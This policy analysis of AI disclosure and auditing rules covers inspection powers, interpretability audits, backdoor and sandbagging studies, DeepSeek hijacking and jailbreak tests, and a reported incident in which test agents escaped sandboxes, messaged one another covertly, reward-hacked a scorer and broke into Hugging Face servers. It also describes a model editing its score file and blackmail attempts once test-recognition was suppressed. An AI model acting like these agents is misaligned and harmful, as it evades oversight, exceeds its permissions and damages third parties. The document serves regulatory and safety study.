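No technical test can show why a developer added a reward signal or whether its testers objected to a release. For those parts of a disclosure, a regulator depends on documents, witnesses and the threat of punishment.

The European Commission has the broadest inspection powers of the regulators discussed here. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and further information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through the provider's online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider might argue that this wording excludes weights because it does not mention them, so a drafter who borrows it should add weights explicitly.

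Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for a false parameter count. By late November, the Commission had held these powers for less than four months, which is too short to judge how readily it will use them.

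Insiders often know about a false statement long before an inspector does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, identifies whistleblower protections as one of the main ways to make developers more transparent. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer outside this group who notices a false entry in a training record would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

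SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from making them about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only large developers face the law's penalties. A false parameter count would rarely qualify as a statement about catastrophic risk, so a state that wants accurate specifications should extend the ban to everything developers must disclose.

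### The dispute over SB 53

ARI, an American advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law gives officials no systematic way to check whether companies comply. California has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, so ARI expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. It wants outside audits and points to bills in Illinois and Michigan that would require them. Illinois has since passed such a law.

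Defenders of SB 53 describe its approach as "trust but verify". In the Carnegie Endowment's report, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and their co-authors argue that companies should design their own safeguards, subject to government checks, because the companies have most of the technical expertise. They present the law as a beginning and expect the evidence it produces to help legislators decide what to require next.

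The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 study, which supports independent checks of companies' safety claims, and ARI quotes that study in its case against the law. They differ mainly over whether a law that allows investigations must also require inspections.

ARI has the better argument on model specifications. Press reports and tips can prompt an investigation when a model causes visible harm. But people outside the company are unlikely to notice that a training record omits a reward signal, so officials would have no reason to investigate. The enforcement gap that Shen and colleagues describe is widest for omissions like this.

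Random inspection would fix much of the problem without an audit of every company. A regulator could pick a tenth of filings at random each year, and its inspectors could hash the weights, count the parameters and compare the modification log with the company's own computer records. If inspectors always recognised a false filing, a company that filed one every year for five years would have a 41% chance of being caught at least once. The regulator would need a few specialists and a legal right to enter companies' premises, which SB 53 does not give it.

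### What each check costs and leaves to trust

| Claim | Check | Cost | What the inspector still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| This file is the disclosed model | Compare hashes | About 35 minutes for a 2.1-terabyte file | The source of the original hash |
| The service runs the disclosed model | Compare its answers with a trusted copy's | From under a cent to about a dollar per audit, plus the trusted copy's answers | That the copy is genuine and the provider does not recognise the auditor |
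| The service runs the disclosed model | Attested hardware | Up to about 15% fewer tokens per second, and under 3% on a busy service | The chip's manufacturer |
| The parameter count is right | Count the parameters in the file | Minutes, once the inspector has access | That the service uses this file |
| The parameter count is right | Estimate the size from outside | Between about 1,400 and 123,000 queries | That the model does not hide what it knows; even then, the estimate may be wrong by a factor of three |
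| The weights came from the stated training | Attested training, for small models and fine-tuning | Special hardware throughout the training run | The manufacturer, and that the data contain nothing harmful |
| The weights came from the stated training | Inspect the records and interview staff, for large models | Specialists' time and a legal right of access | That the developer kept honest records |

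## Explaining behaviour from disclosed weights and training records

A bank refuses a woman's credit card application within seconds. When she asks why, the bank replies that its system is a neural network with 175 billion parameters, trained on 45 terabytes of text. This example is adapted from *The Glass Box Paradox*, which Farahany (2025) wrote for her law course at Duke University. She contrasts that reply with one the applicant could use, that her debt payments take up 47% of her income and the bank's limit is 43%. The first reply could be true, and a hash could prove that the bank ran exactly that model, but the reply doesn't explain the refusal, because the bank could send the same one to everyone it approved.

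The applicant wanted an explanation of one output, but the bank gave her a description of the system. A regulator looking for discrimination would need to predict how the model treats a whole class of applicants, such as tenants in a poor district.

For a very small model, the description is enough to meet all of these requests. The lender's model, for example, has three parameters, with weights 1, −2 and 0. With income measured in units of $10,000, an applicant who earns $30,000 and missed two payments scores 3 − 4 = −1, so the lender refuses the loan.

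| Request | The lender's model | A large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | One equation and three numbers | Architecture, parameter count, weights and training record |
| Explain this output | With one missed payment instead of two, she would have scored 1 and got the loan | Change the application and run it again, or study the model's internal activity |
| Predict a class of cases | Anyone who missed three payments needs an income above $60,000 | Test many applications, and accept that some cases go untested |

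Someone with a language model's weights can trace every step of its arithmetic. For a dense model with 175 billion parameters, that means about 350 billion operations per token. The record would be complete, but nobody could tell from reading it why the model refused a request.

A short reason, by contrast, may be false. Farahany warns that people may have made up the neat figure about debt afterwards to approximate what the model did. In another of her examples, a bank attributes 40% of its decision to refuse a woman a mortgage to late payments, though she has never paid late.

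An examiner can test a bank's stated reason for refusing an application without understanding the model's internals. If the bank says that debt decided the case, the examiner can lower the debt figure from 47% to 42% and rerun the application with everything else unchanged. A language model's answers vary, so the examiner should run both the original and the altered application many times. If the model refuses the original 95 times out of 100 and the altered one 10 times out of 100, debt mattered, though it may not be the only thing that did. A different postcode might have had the same effect. The test also has to use the version of the model that made the decision, with the same system prompt, so it depends on the bank's records.

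### The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a woman identified as CK a €10-a-month contract, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which did not fit the refusal.

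An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over about a year. With this material she could have checked the company's explanation.

The EU judges instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Giving her only a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company has to make clear which of her data it used and how, however complex the calculation. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which is the kind of answer the small lender can give.

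The formula still matters under the ruling. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with this requirement. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, notes that the Vienna court still had to decide the dispute.

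A drafter can divide disclosure the same way, giving the person affected a short reason and an official the weights and records needed to check that it is true. CK's case shows why both are necessary, since the information she had received appeared to contradict the real assessment.

The ruling also puts pressure on companies that want to use language models for such decisions. A bank that can't work out why its model refused someone can't use the model's complexity as an excuse, so a simpler scoring system may be safer. But the right covers only personal data and fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It would not have helped a ChatGPT user who wanted to know why GPT-4o had become so flattering.

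### What publication leaves obscure

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people can't understand an algorithm. A company may keep it secret, the people affected may lack the training to read it, or the way a machine-learning system works may not match the way people reason. Burrell illustrates the last problem with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network does not divide the task into steps a person might use, such as looking for a closed loop or a horizontal bar.

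Disclosure removes secrecy, and experts can help readers who lack technical training. Neither solves the mismatch between how a language model computes and how humans reason, which is the main obstacle to explaining its behaviour. A law that requires developers to publish weights may therefore achieve full disclosure and still leave a credit applicant no better informed.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues make a related argument about ordinary software, that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Even experts can find it hard to predict what a program will do by reading its code, and the published code may not be the code that made a particular decision. They propose instead that an organisation use cryptography to commit to its rule in advance and later prove, without revealing the rule, that it applied the same one to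 everyone.

Such a proof would protect applicants from a lender that secretly changes its rule for some of them, but it would not show whether the rule is sensible. The lender whose weights reward missed payments would still pass if it applied those weights consistently.

Weights, unlike source code, are not readable. Publishing the training data as well helps only a little because, as Zingg and colleagues point out, the data are too vast for anyone to inspect closely, even with automated tools. Outsiders can still search the data, but only for things they already know to look for, such as questions from a benchmark that the developer claims the model had never seen. Finding those questions can explain a suspiciously good score.

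### Searching for a hidden objective

To test what a well-equipped examiner can find, researchers have hidden something in a model and asked others to look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit mistakes in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. The model read invented documents about such mistakes, including one that said reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. It then began to exploit the mistakes, even some it had only read about. The researchers also trained it not to admit this objective when questioned.

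Four teams had three days to investigate a model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts that might elicit answers the model would not normally give, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can often label with a concept.

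This is good evidence that fuller access helps, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the fourth team lacked both. The training data also included documents describing the mistakes the model exploited. An examiner searching a real company's data is unlikely to find the problem described so explicitly.

Examiners did much worse in a later experiment, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). It studied models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. One group, at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, prepared five models. Two hid their abilities, and three were honest but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second group had access to the models' internal activity and 160 person-hours to work out which was which. It classified only one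 of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and flagging all three honest ones as underperforming.

The examiners then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would average 2.5 correct answers. Training on a single worked example of the test task restored full performance in the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, so it was better at removing underperformance than at identifying which models were underperforming.

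The examiners did not know how the models had been trained. With an honest training record, they could have found out almost immediately, because the recorded aim of the training would have been quite different for the two kinds of model. A developer that wanted to deceive an examiner would falsify that entry, so the experiment fairly represents an audit in which the inspector can trust the weights but not the records. It can't provide a general success rate, because it had only one team of examiners and ten models across the practice and final rounds.

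### AuditBench

Experiments with human teams are slow, and a team that knows the answer cannot take part again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human examiners with an AI model that investigates other models. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The versions also differ in how they were taught the behaviour and how strongly they were trained not to confess.

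The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool at a time. At the end it made ten guesses, and a separate model checked whether any described the hidden behaviour. The team ran this test 16 times for every combination of model and tool. Ten guesses is a generous allowance, so the success rates below probably overstate the investigator's ability.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
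|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the models that the team had trained most thoroughly not to confess, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

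Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had evidence but failed to reach the answer from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked out internal features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. The adjustment towards honesty hindered the investigation because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

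Internal evidence helped more in other cases. With an easy version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts using chat alone. The investigator found it in eight attempts with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, but in 15 with a helper that wrote varied openings for the model's answers.

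Examiners may still need the weights even though some black-box tools have succeeded. These tools let the investigator write the beginning of the model's answer or have the model continue plain text outside the chat format. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do both, but a company can leave these options out of its public service. A disclosure rule that grants an examiner black-box access should therefore list both options.

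The investigator was also a small model that had to interpret long, noisy internal readings. A stronger investigator, or an experienced person, might make better use of them. AuditBench measures how well a tool works for this investigator, and the ranking of the tools could change within a year.

### Comparing a model before and after training

An examiner who has two versions of a model can study what changed between them. For the two lenders, subtracting the weights is enough. The weights go from 1, −2 and 0 to −1, 2 and 0, a change of −2, 4 and 0, so the second lender penalises income and rewards missed payments. But subtracting the weights of two language models gives billions of differences that are no easier to read than the weights.

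Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the models' internal activity instead. They gave both versions the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and looked at the activity in a middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For each position they calculated

difference = average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before

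Researchers turned each difference in activity between the original and fine-tuned models into a list of related words. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it was writing, which exaggerated whatever the training had changed. When a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice was altered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started promoting high-growth stocks.

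The team applied the method to 33 fine-tuned models with between one and 32 billion parameters. An AI investigator that saw the method's results and could put five questions to each pair of models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best investigator without the results did so for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. Identifying the details was harder, with the first investigator scoring at least four out of five for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

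Training on lists of numbers had given one of the 33 models a preference for cats, as it had given Cloud and colleagues' model a preference for owls. The word "cat" ranked high in the list of words that the comparison produced for this model. Without anyone questioning the models, the method also revealed signs of bad training data or abnormal behaviour in three of six models that narrow training had made misaligned on unrelated subjects.

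This is the most useful of these results for drafting a rule on training modifications, because it gives an examiner a way to test a record. If the record says that a developer fine-tuned a model on customer service conversations, but the comparison produces words about investments, the examiner has a good reason to ask for the data. The examiner needs the weights of both the parent model and the new one, so a rule should require developers to keep the parent's weights for as long as they keep the record. An earlier ancestor can sometimes replace the immediate parent. When the team compared fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before any chat training, the investigator still identified the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well.

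The method has a serious limit. The team found that the broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The traces of narrow training also shrank sharply when the team mixed in unrelated text, even when that text was only one part in eleven of the data. With equal amounts of both, the investigators' average score fell to two out of five or lower. Companies routinely mix many kinds of data in post-training for ordinary reasons, so the comparison would often find nothing in an update like OpenAI's to GPT-4o. Words that match an undisclosed subject are still evidence against a developer, but a developer may have trained on such a subject even if no matching words appear.

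### What interpretability can do in 2026

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal activity produces its outputs. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that turns part of a model's internal activity into a list of words.

Each layer of a model passes on a long list of numbers. The lens estimates how a small change to that list would affect what the model writes, at that point in the text or later. Suppose that raising one of the numbers by 0.1 raises the final score of the word "fraud" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The effects per unit are 3 and 1, so the average is 2. The lens does this for all the numbers at once, over a thousand texts:

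J = average of (change in the last layer's activity ÷ change in this layer's activity)

Each layer has its own table of numbers, J. Multiplying a layer's current activity by J and applying the model's usual output step ranks every token by how strongly that activity favours it. Averaging over many texts separates the model's general tendency to bring up a concept from the specific words it is about to write.

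The words the lens lists could be a by-product that plays no part in the answer, so the researchers tested this by changing the model's internal activity. When Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. For this output, they could identify an intermediate step and show that the answer depended on it.

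The lens has also been useful in audits. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the file of scores instead. As the model wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In a model that researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, the lens showed "fraud" and "secretly" at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests, even where the code looked unremarkable. It showed no such words in an unmodified model.

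Anthropic interprets such words as signs of intent. A more cautious interpretation is that the model's activity represented the concept of manipulation, which could also happen when a model reads about manipulation or avoids it. The case for intent is stronger when changing the pattern changes the behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took an opportunity to blackmail an executive, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to the idea of a staged test, the model sometimes attempted blackmail. Its good conduct had therefore depended at least partly on those patterns, which its answers alone would not have revealed.

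Researchers can also use the lens to compare stages of training. In one example, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently unaware of the danger. The lens shows "WARNING" while the finished model is still processing the message, but only after the base model has begun its answer. The lens can therefore detect an effect of broad post-training, which left few traces that Minder and colleagues could find.

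Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It finds only single-token concepts, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and it captures less than a tenth of the total activity. Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts when the researchers removed that activity, although it lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps. An examiner who sees no suspicious word therefore can't assume that nothing suspicious is going on.

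### How much an examiner can promise

Nearly all of these audits used models that researchers had altered on purpose, which may make the methods look better than they are. Planting one behaviour with a few thousand similar examples leaves a more concentrated trace than reward signals that gradually push a model towards flattery. The examiners also knew they were taking part in an exercise, so they had reason to keep looking, whereas in a real audit nobody can tell them whether there is anything to find.

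Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide behaviour in certain simple kinds of model so that no practical test will detect it, even one that uses the weights and training data. A proof about simple models doesn't show that anyone has done this to a commercial language model, but it does mean that a law shouldn't treat an inspection of the weights as a guarantee that a model has no hidden behaviour.

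### Whether disclosure is worth having

Sceptics argue that disclosure is useless until interpretability improves, because people can't explain a model's behaviour from weights they can't read. They are right that it is currently useless to the credit applicant and to most members of the public. AuditBench also partly supports their argument, since access to internal activity added little there.

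Training records and tests can help explain a model's behaviour without anyone reading its weights. OpenAI, for example, used its own records and tests to trace GPT-4o's flattery to changes that included a new reward signal. Such records can explain why a tendency appeared, even if they can't explain a particular flattering answer. OpenAI could test the explanation by retraining the model without the new signal and checking whether the flattery disappeared, but an outsider with only the final weights would not have known to try this.

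Supporters of disclosure argue that outsiders can't develop or check interpretability without it, and the evidence for this is strong. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their 56 models from Llama, and Minder and colleagues used Llama, Qwen and Gemma, all of which have downloadable weights. But outsiders can't check what Anthropic says the lens showed inside Claude. They can test whether the lens works, because the company has published code for the method and helped set up a demonstration on open-weight models.

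This is a stronger argument for wide research access than for publishing every model. Examiners could use the lens on a closed model remotely if the developer let them read and change its internal activity. Publication is most valuable for models that many researchers can study and compare, which need not be the most capable ones. But methods developed on smaller models may fail on larger ones, so some examiners will also need access to the most advanced closed models.

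A drafter should therefore ask for explanations separately and state the question each one must answer. For the bank, the rule could require a short reason for every refusal and the smallest change in the applicant's data that would have reversed it. The bank would keep the exact model version, system prompt and application so that an inspector could rerun the case. For a developer that modifies a model, the rule could give examiners the weights from before and after the change, the training record, and permission to train copies of both. The examiners should report what they looked for and how, as well as what they found, because failing to find a hidden objective with a sparse autoencoder and two days of prompting doesn't show that the model has none.

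## Adding the evidence that a safety judgement needs

Suppose a company called Larkspur wants to sell hospitals an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools as well as answering questions. The agent will find and repair faults in the hospitals' computers. Larkspur gives a regulator the model's weights, a parameter count of 400 billion (30 billion of them active) and a full log of training modifications, all of which inspectors have confirmed is accurate. The regulator now has to judge how likely the agent is to break into a computer system it has no permission to enter.

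The regulator wants safety assurance, which is confidence justified by evidence that a model in a stated use will not cause a stated harm. To get it, the regulator can look in Larkspur's file for answers to four questions.

| Question | What the file contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model break into a system? | Weights that testers can run, and a rough idea of which models to compare it with | How far it gets with good tools and plenty of time |
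| Would it? | A record of what training rewarded, so testers know where to look | How often it tries, and in what circumstances |
| Do the safeguards hold? | The refusals trained into the weights, which testers can attack | Filters, monitoring, and the staff who respond to alerts |
| What can it reach? | Nothing | Passwords, tools and network connections |

The file helps with the first two questions and part of the third, but doesn't fully answer any of them. It could settle the first only for a very simple model like the lender's, which has three parameters and plainly can't break into anything. The file does establish whether Larkspur's test results come from the version on sale, because the hashes and the log identify that version.

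To estimate the risk, the regulator needs other numbers. Suppose hospitals give the agent a million tasks a month, it tries to enter a forbidden system once in 100,000 tasks, and a monitor stops nine attempts in ten:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/10 = 1 attempt a month that gets past the monitor

Whether that attempt succeeds depends on the model's skill and the hospital's network. None of these numbers is in the file. The calculation also assumes that the monitor misses attempts at random. A model that finds an unusual way in may be harder to catch, so the true figure could be higher.

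If Larkspur sold the same model to a customer that gave it internet access, the risk would rise even though the file was unchanged. Tse and colleagues say that the risks of open-weight models can likewise change significantly with the setting, even if the models' capabilities do not.

### Tests of DeepSeek's public weights

Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so their weights are fully disclosed. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests commercial AI, published an evaluation of three of the models: R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately by CAISI with universities and other agencies. CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.

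Some tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker tries to use malicious instructions to divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8%.

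These figures came from running the models. R1-0528's weights had been public for about four months by then, but nobody could have found the 94% figure by inspecting them. The parameter count would not have helped either, because all three DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters and they were not equally secure. A record of DeepSeek's training might have shown how much effort went into resisting such attacks. That would have been a reason to run the tests, but the tests would still have been necessary.

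Because the weights are public, anyone who doubts the results can repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. Readers have some reason to want a second opinion, because the president had told CAISI in his AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The percentages apply only to the versions that CAISI tested, so DeepSeek V4 needs its own evaluation.

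### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to Internal Model 1 (IM1), a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. But in May, agents in training had begun leaving one another messages on an internal service that the sandboxes could reach. Later that month, an agent used the service to get onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May, but the managers who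 dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. According to its summary, reposted in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every exercise, and that they then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats.

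Some agents had read that the scorer would check how they got each answer, so they went looking for proper solutions on other companies' systems. On 10 July one agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Over the next two days the agents got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to its own agents.

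OpenAI lists four causes: reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend), persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The evidence of persistence comes from 198 exercises that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to IM1. Training had reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made IM1 more likely to do the same in the tests.

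Some agents saw what was on the message board, called it unethical and left. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

The account of causes comes mainly from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The behaviour had started in training two months earlier.

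### Whether a specification would have warned of it

OpenAI describes IM1 as comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, whose agents played a much smaller part in the attack. A reader could not have predicted from the models' parameter counts alone which one would lead it.

The weights would have let an examiner run IM1, but the examiner would still have had to think of testing many agents together, on impossible tasks, with a service they could communicate through. OpenAI had the weights and did not foresee the attack. One of the outside investigators described her own surprise in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

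Afterwards OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. The company measured this itself on one set of exercises, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. Still, two products with the same weights could differ greatly in risk, and a specification of the model would not show the difference.

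A modification record would have come closest to a warning. It would have listed reinforcement learning in which some agents could delegate work to others, and OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. But the entry would have looked harmless in advance, because OpenAI deliberately trains agents to cooperate. The rise in probing would have been a real warning, but OpenAI discovered it only after the attack, when it searched its training records with a monitor it had improved using hindsight.

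The clearest warnings before the attack on Hugging Face were events, such as an agent getting onto the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. A drafter can therefore make a modification record much more useful by requiring developers to list the security incidents during each training run, who heard about them and how those people responded.

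### Tests, and models that recognise them

Larkspur's regulator needs tests that resemble the agent's work in a hospital, and many of them. If the agent makes a forbidden attempt in a fraction p of tasks, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If an agent attempts the behaviour being tested with a small probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no attempts in n trials is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without an attempt, the regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the agent attempts the behaviour less than once in 100,000 tasks, Larkspur would need about 300,000 trials without an attempt. These would count only for that version of the model and for similar conditions.

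Tests can stop a bad release, as they did in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra after comparing it with its predecessor, GPT‑6 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). A comparison like this requires both versions of the model.

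A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Suppose Larkspur's agent makes a forbidden attempt in 1% of real tasks, but in only 0.1% of those that it takes for tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%

The measured rate is then less than a third of the real rate of 1%. If the testers can tell which tests the agent recognised, they can report the other results separately and get closer to the real rate. But the agent can recognise a test without writing that down, and the tests it fails to recognise may differ from the rest in other ways.

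Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes attempted blackmail once researchers had suppressed its internal signs of recognising a staged test, which suggests that recognising a test can make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Recognition had the opposite effect in the Hugging Face incident, where agents knew that they were in an evaluation and their attempts to satisfy its scorer led them to attack a real company. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will always behave at its best in a test.

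OpenAI now proposes that developers track how often models recognise tests and set a rate at which further progress is blocked, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. To measure that rate, testers need the exact version of the model and, ideally, access to its internal activity. They also need the modification record to show whether the programs that scored the model in training could see its written reasoning. If the programs could see it, the model may have learned to leave out incriminating thoughts, which makes its reasoning weaker evidence of whether it recognised a test.

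### Safety cases

Test results still need an argument that connects them to a decision. Engineers in other safety-critical industries call this argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments, using a similar definition from the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic notes that a full case could run to hundreds of pages, and that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably out of reach. The aim is a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

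Larkspur might claim that its agent, in the version with a given hash and on a hospital network without internet access, will break into a forbidden system less than once a year. The argument could have three parts:

- **The agent rarely tries.** Larkspur ran 300,000 trials without a forbidden attempt, so at a million tasks a month the regulator should expect at most about 120 attempts a year.
- **The monitor stops nine attempts in ten.** Testers staged attacks to measure this. About 12 attempts a year would get through.
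- **The network stops most of those.** To keep the total below one a year, it has to block more than 11 of the 12.

With the argument laid out this way, the regulator can see how good the network has to be, whether Larkspur has tested it thoroughly enough to show that it is, and when the case is out of date. If Larkspur fine-tunes the model, the regulator can tell from the log that the 300,000 trials were run on older weights. The first part of the argument then needs new evidence, and the second probably does too. The network test remains valid unless the new version is better at finding ways through the network.

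On 29 September 2026, after another agent had got onto the internet, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI asks developers to review training tasks for loopholes, attack their own sandboxes using partly trained copies of the model, and keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. A monitor should be able to pause a run automatically. According to thezvi, OpenAI also calls for written dissents and approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them all and still have no safety case for a product.

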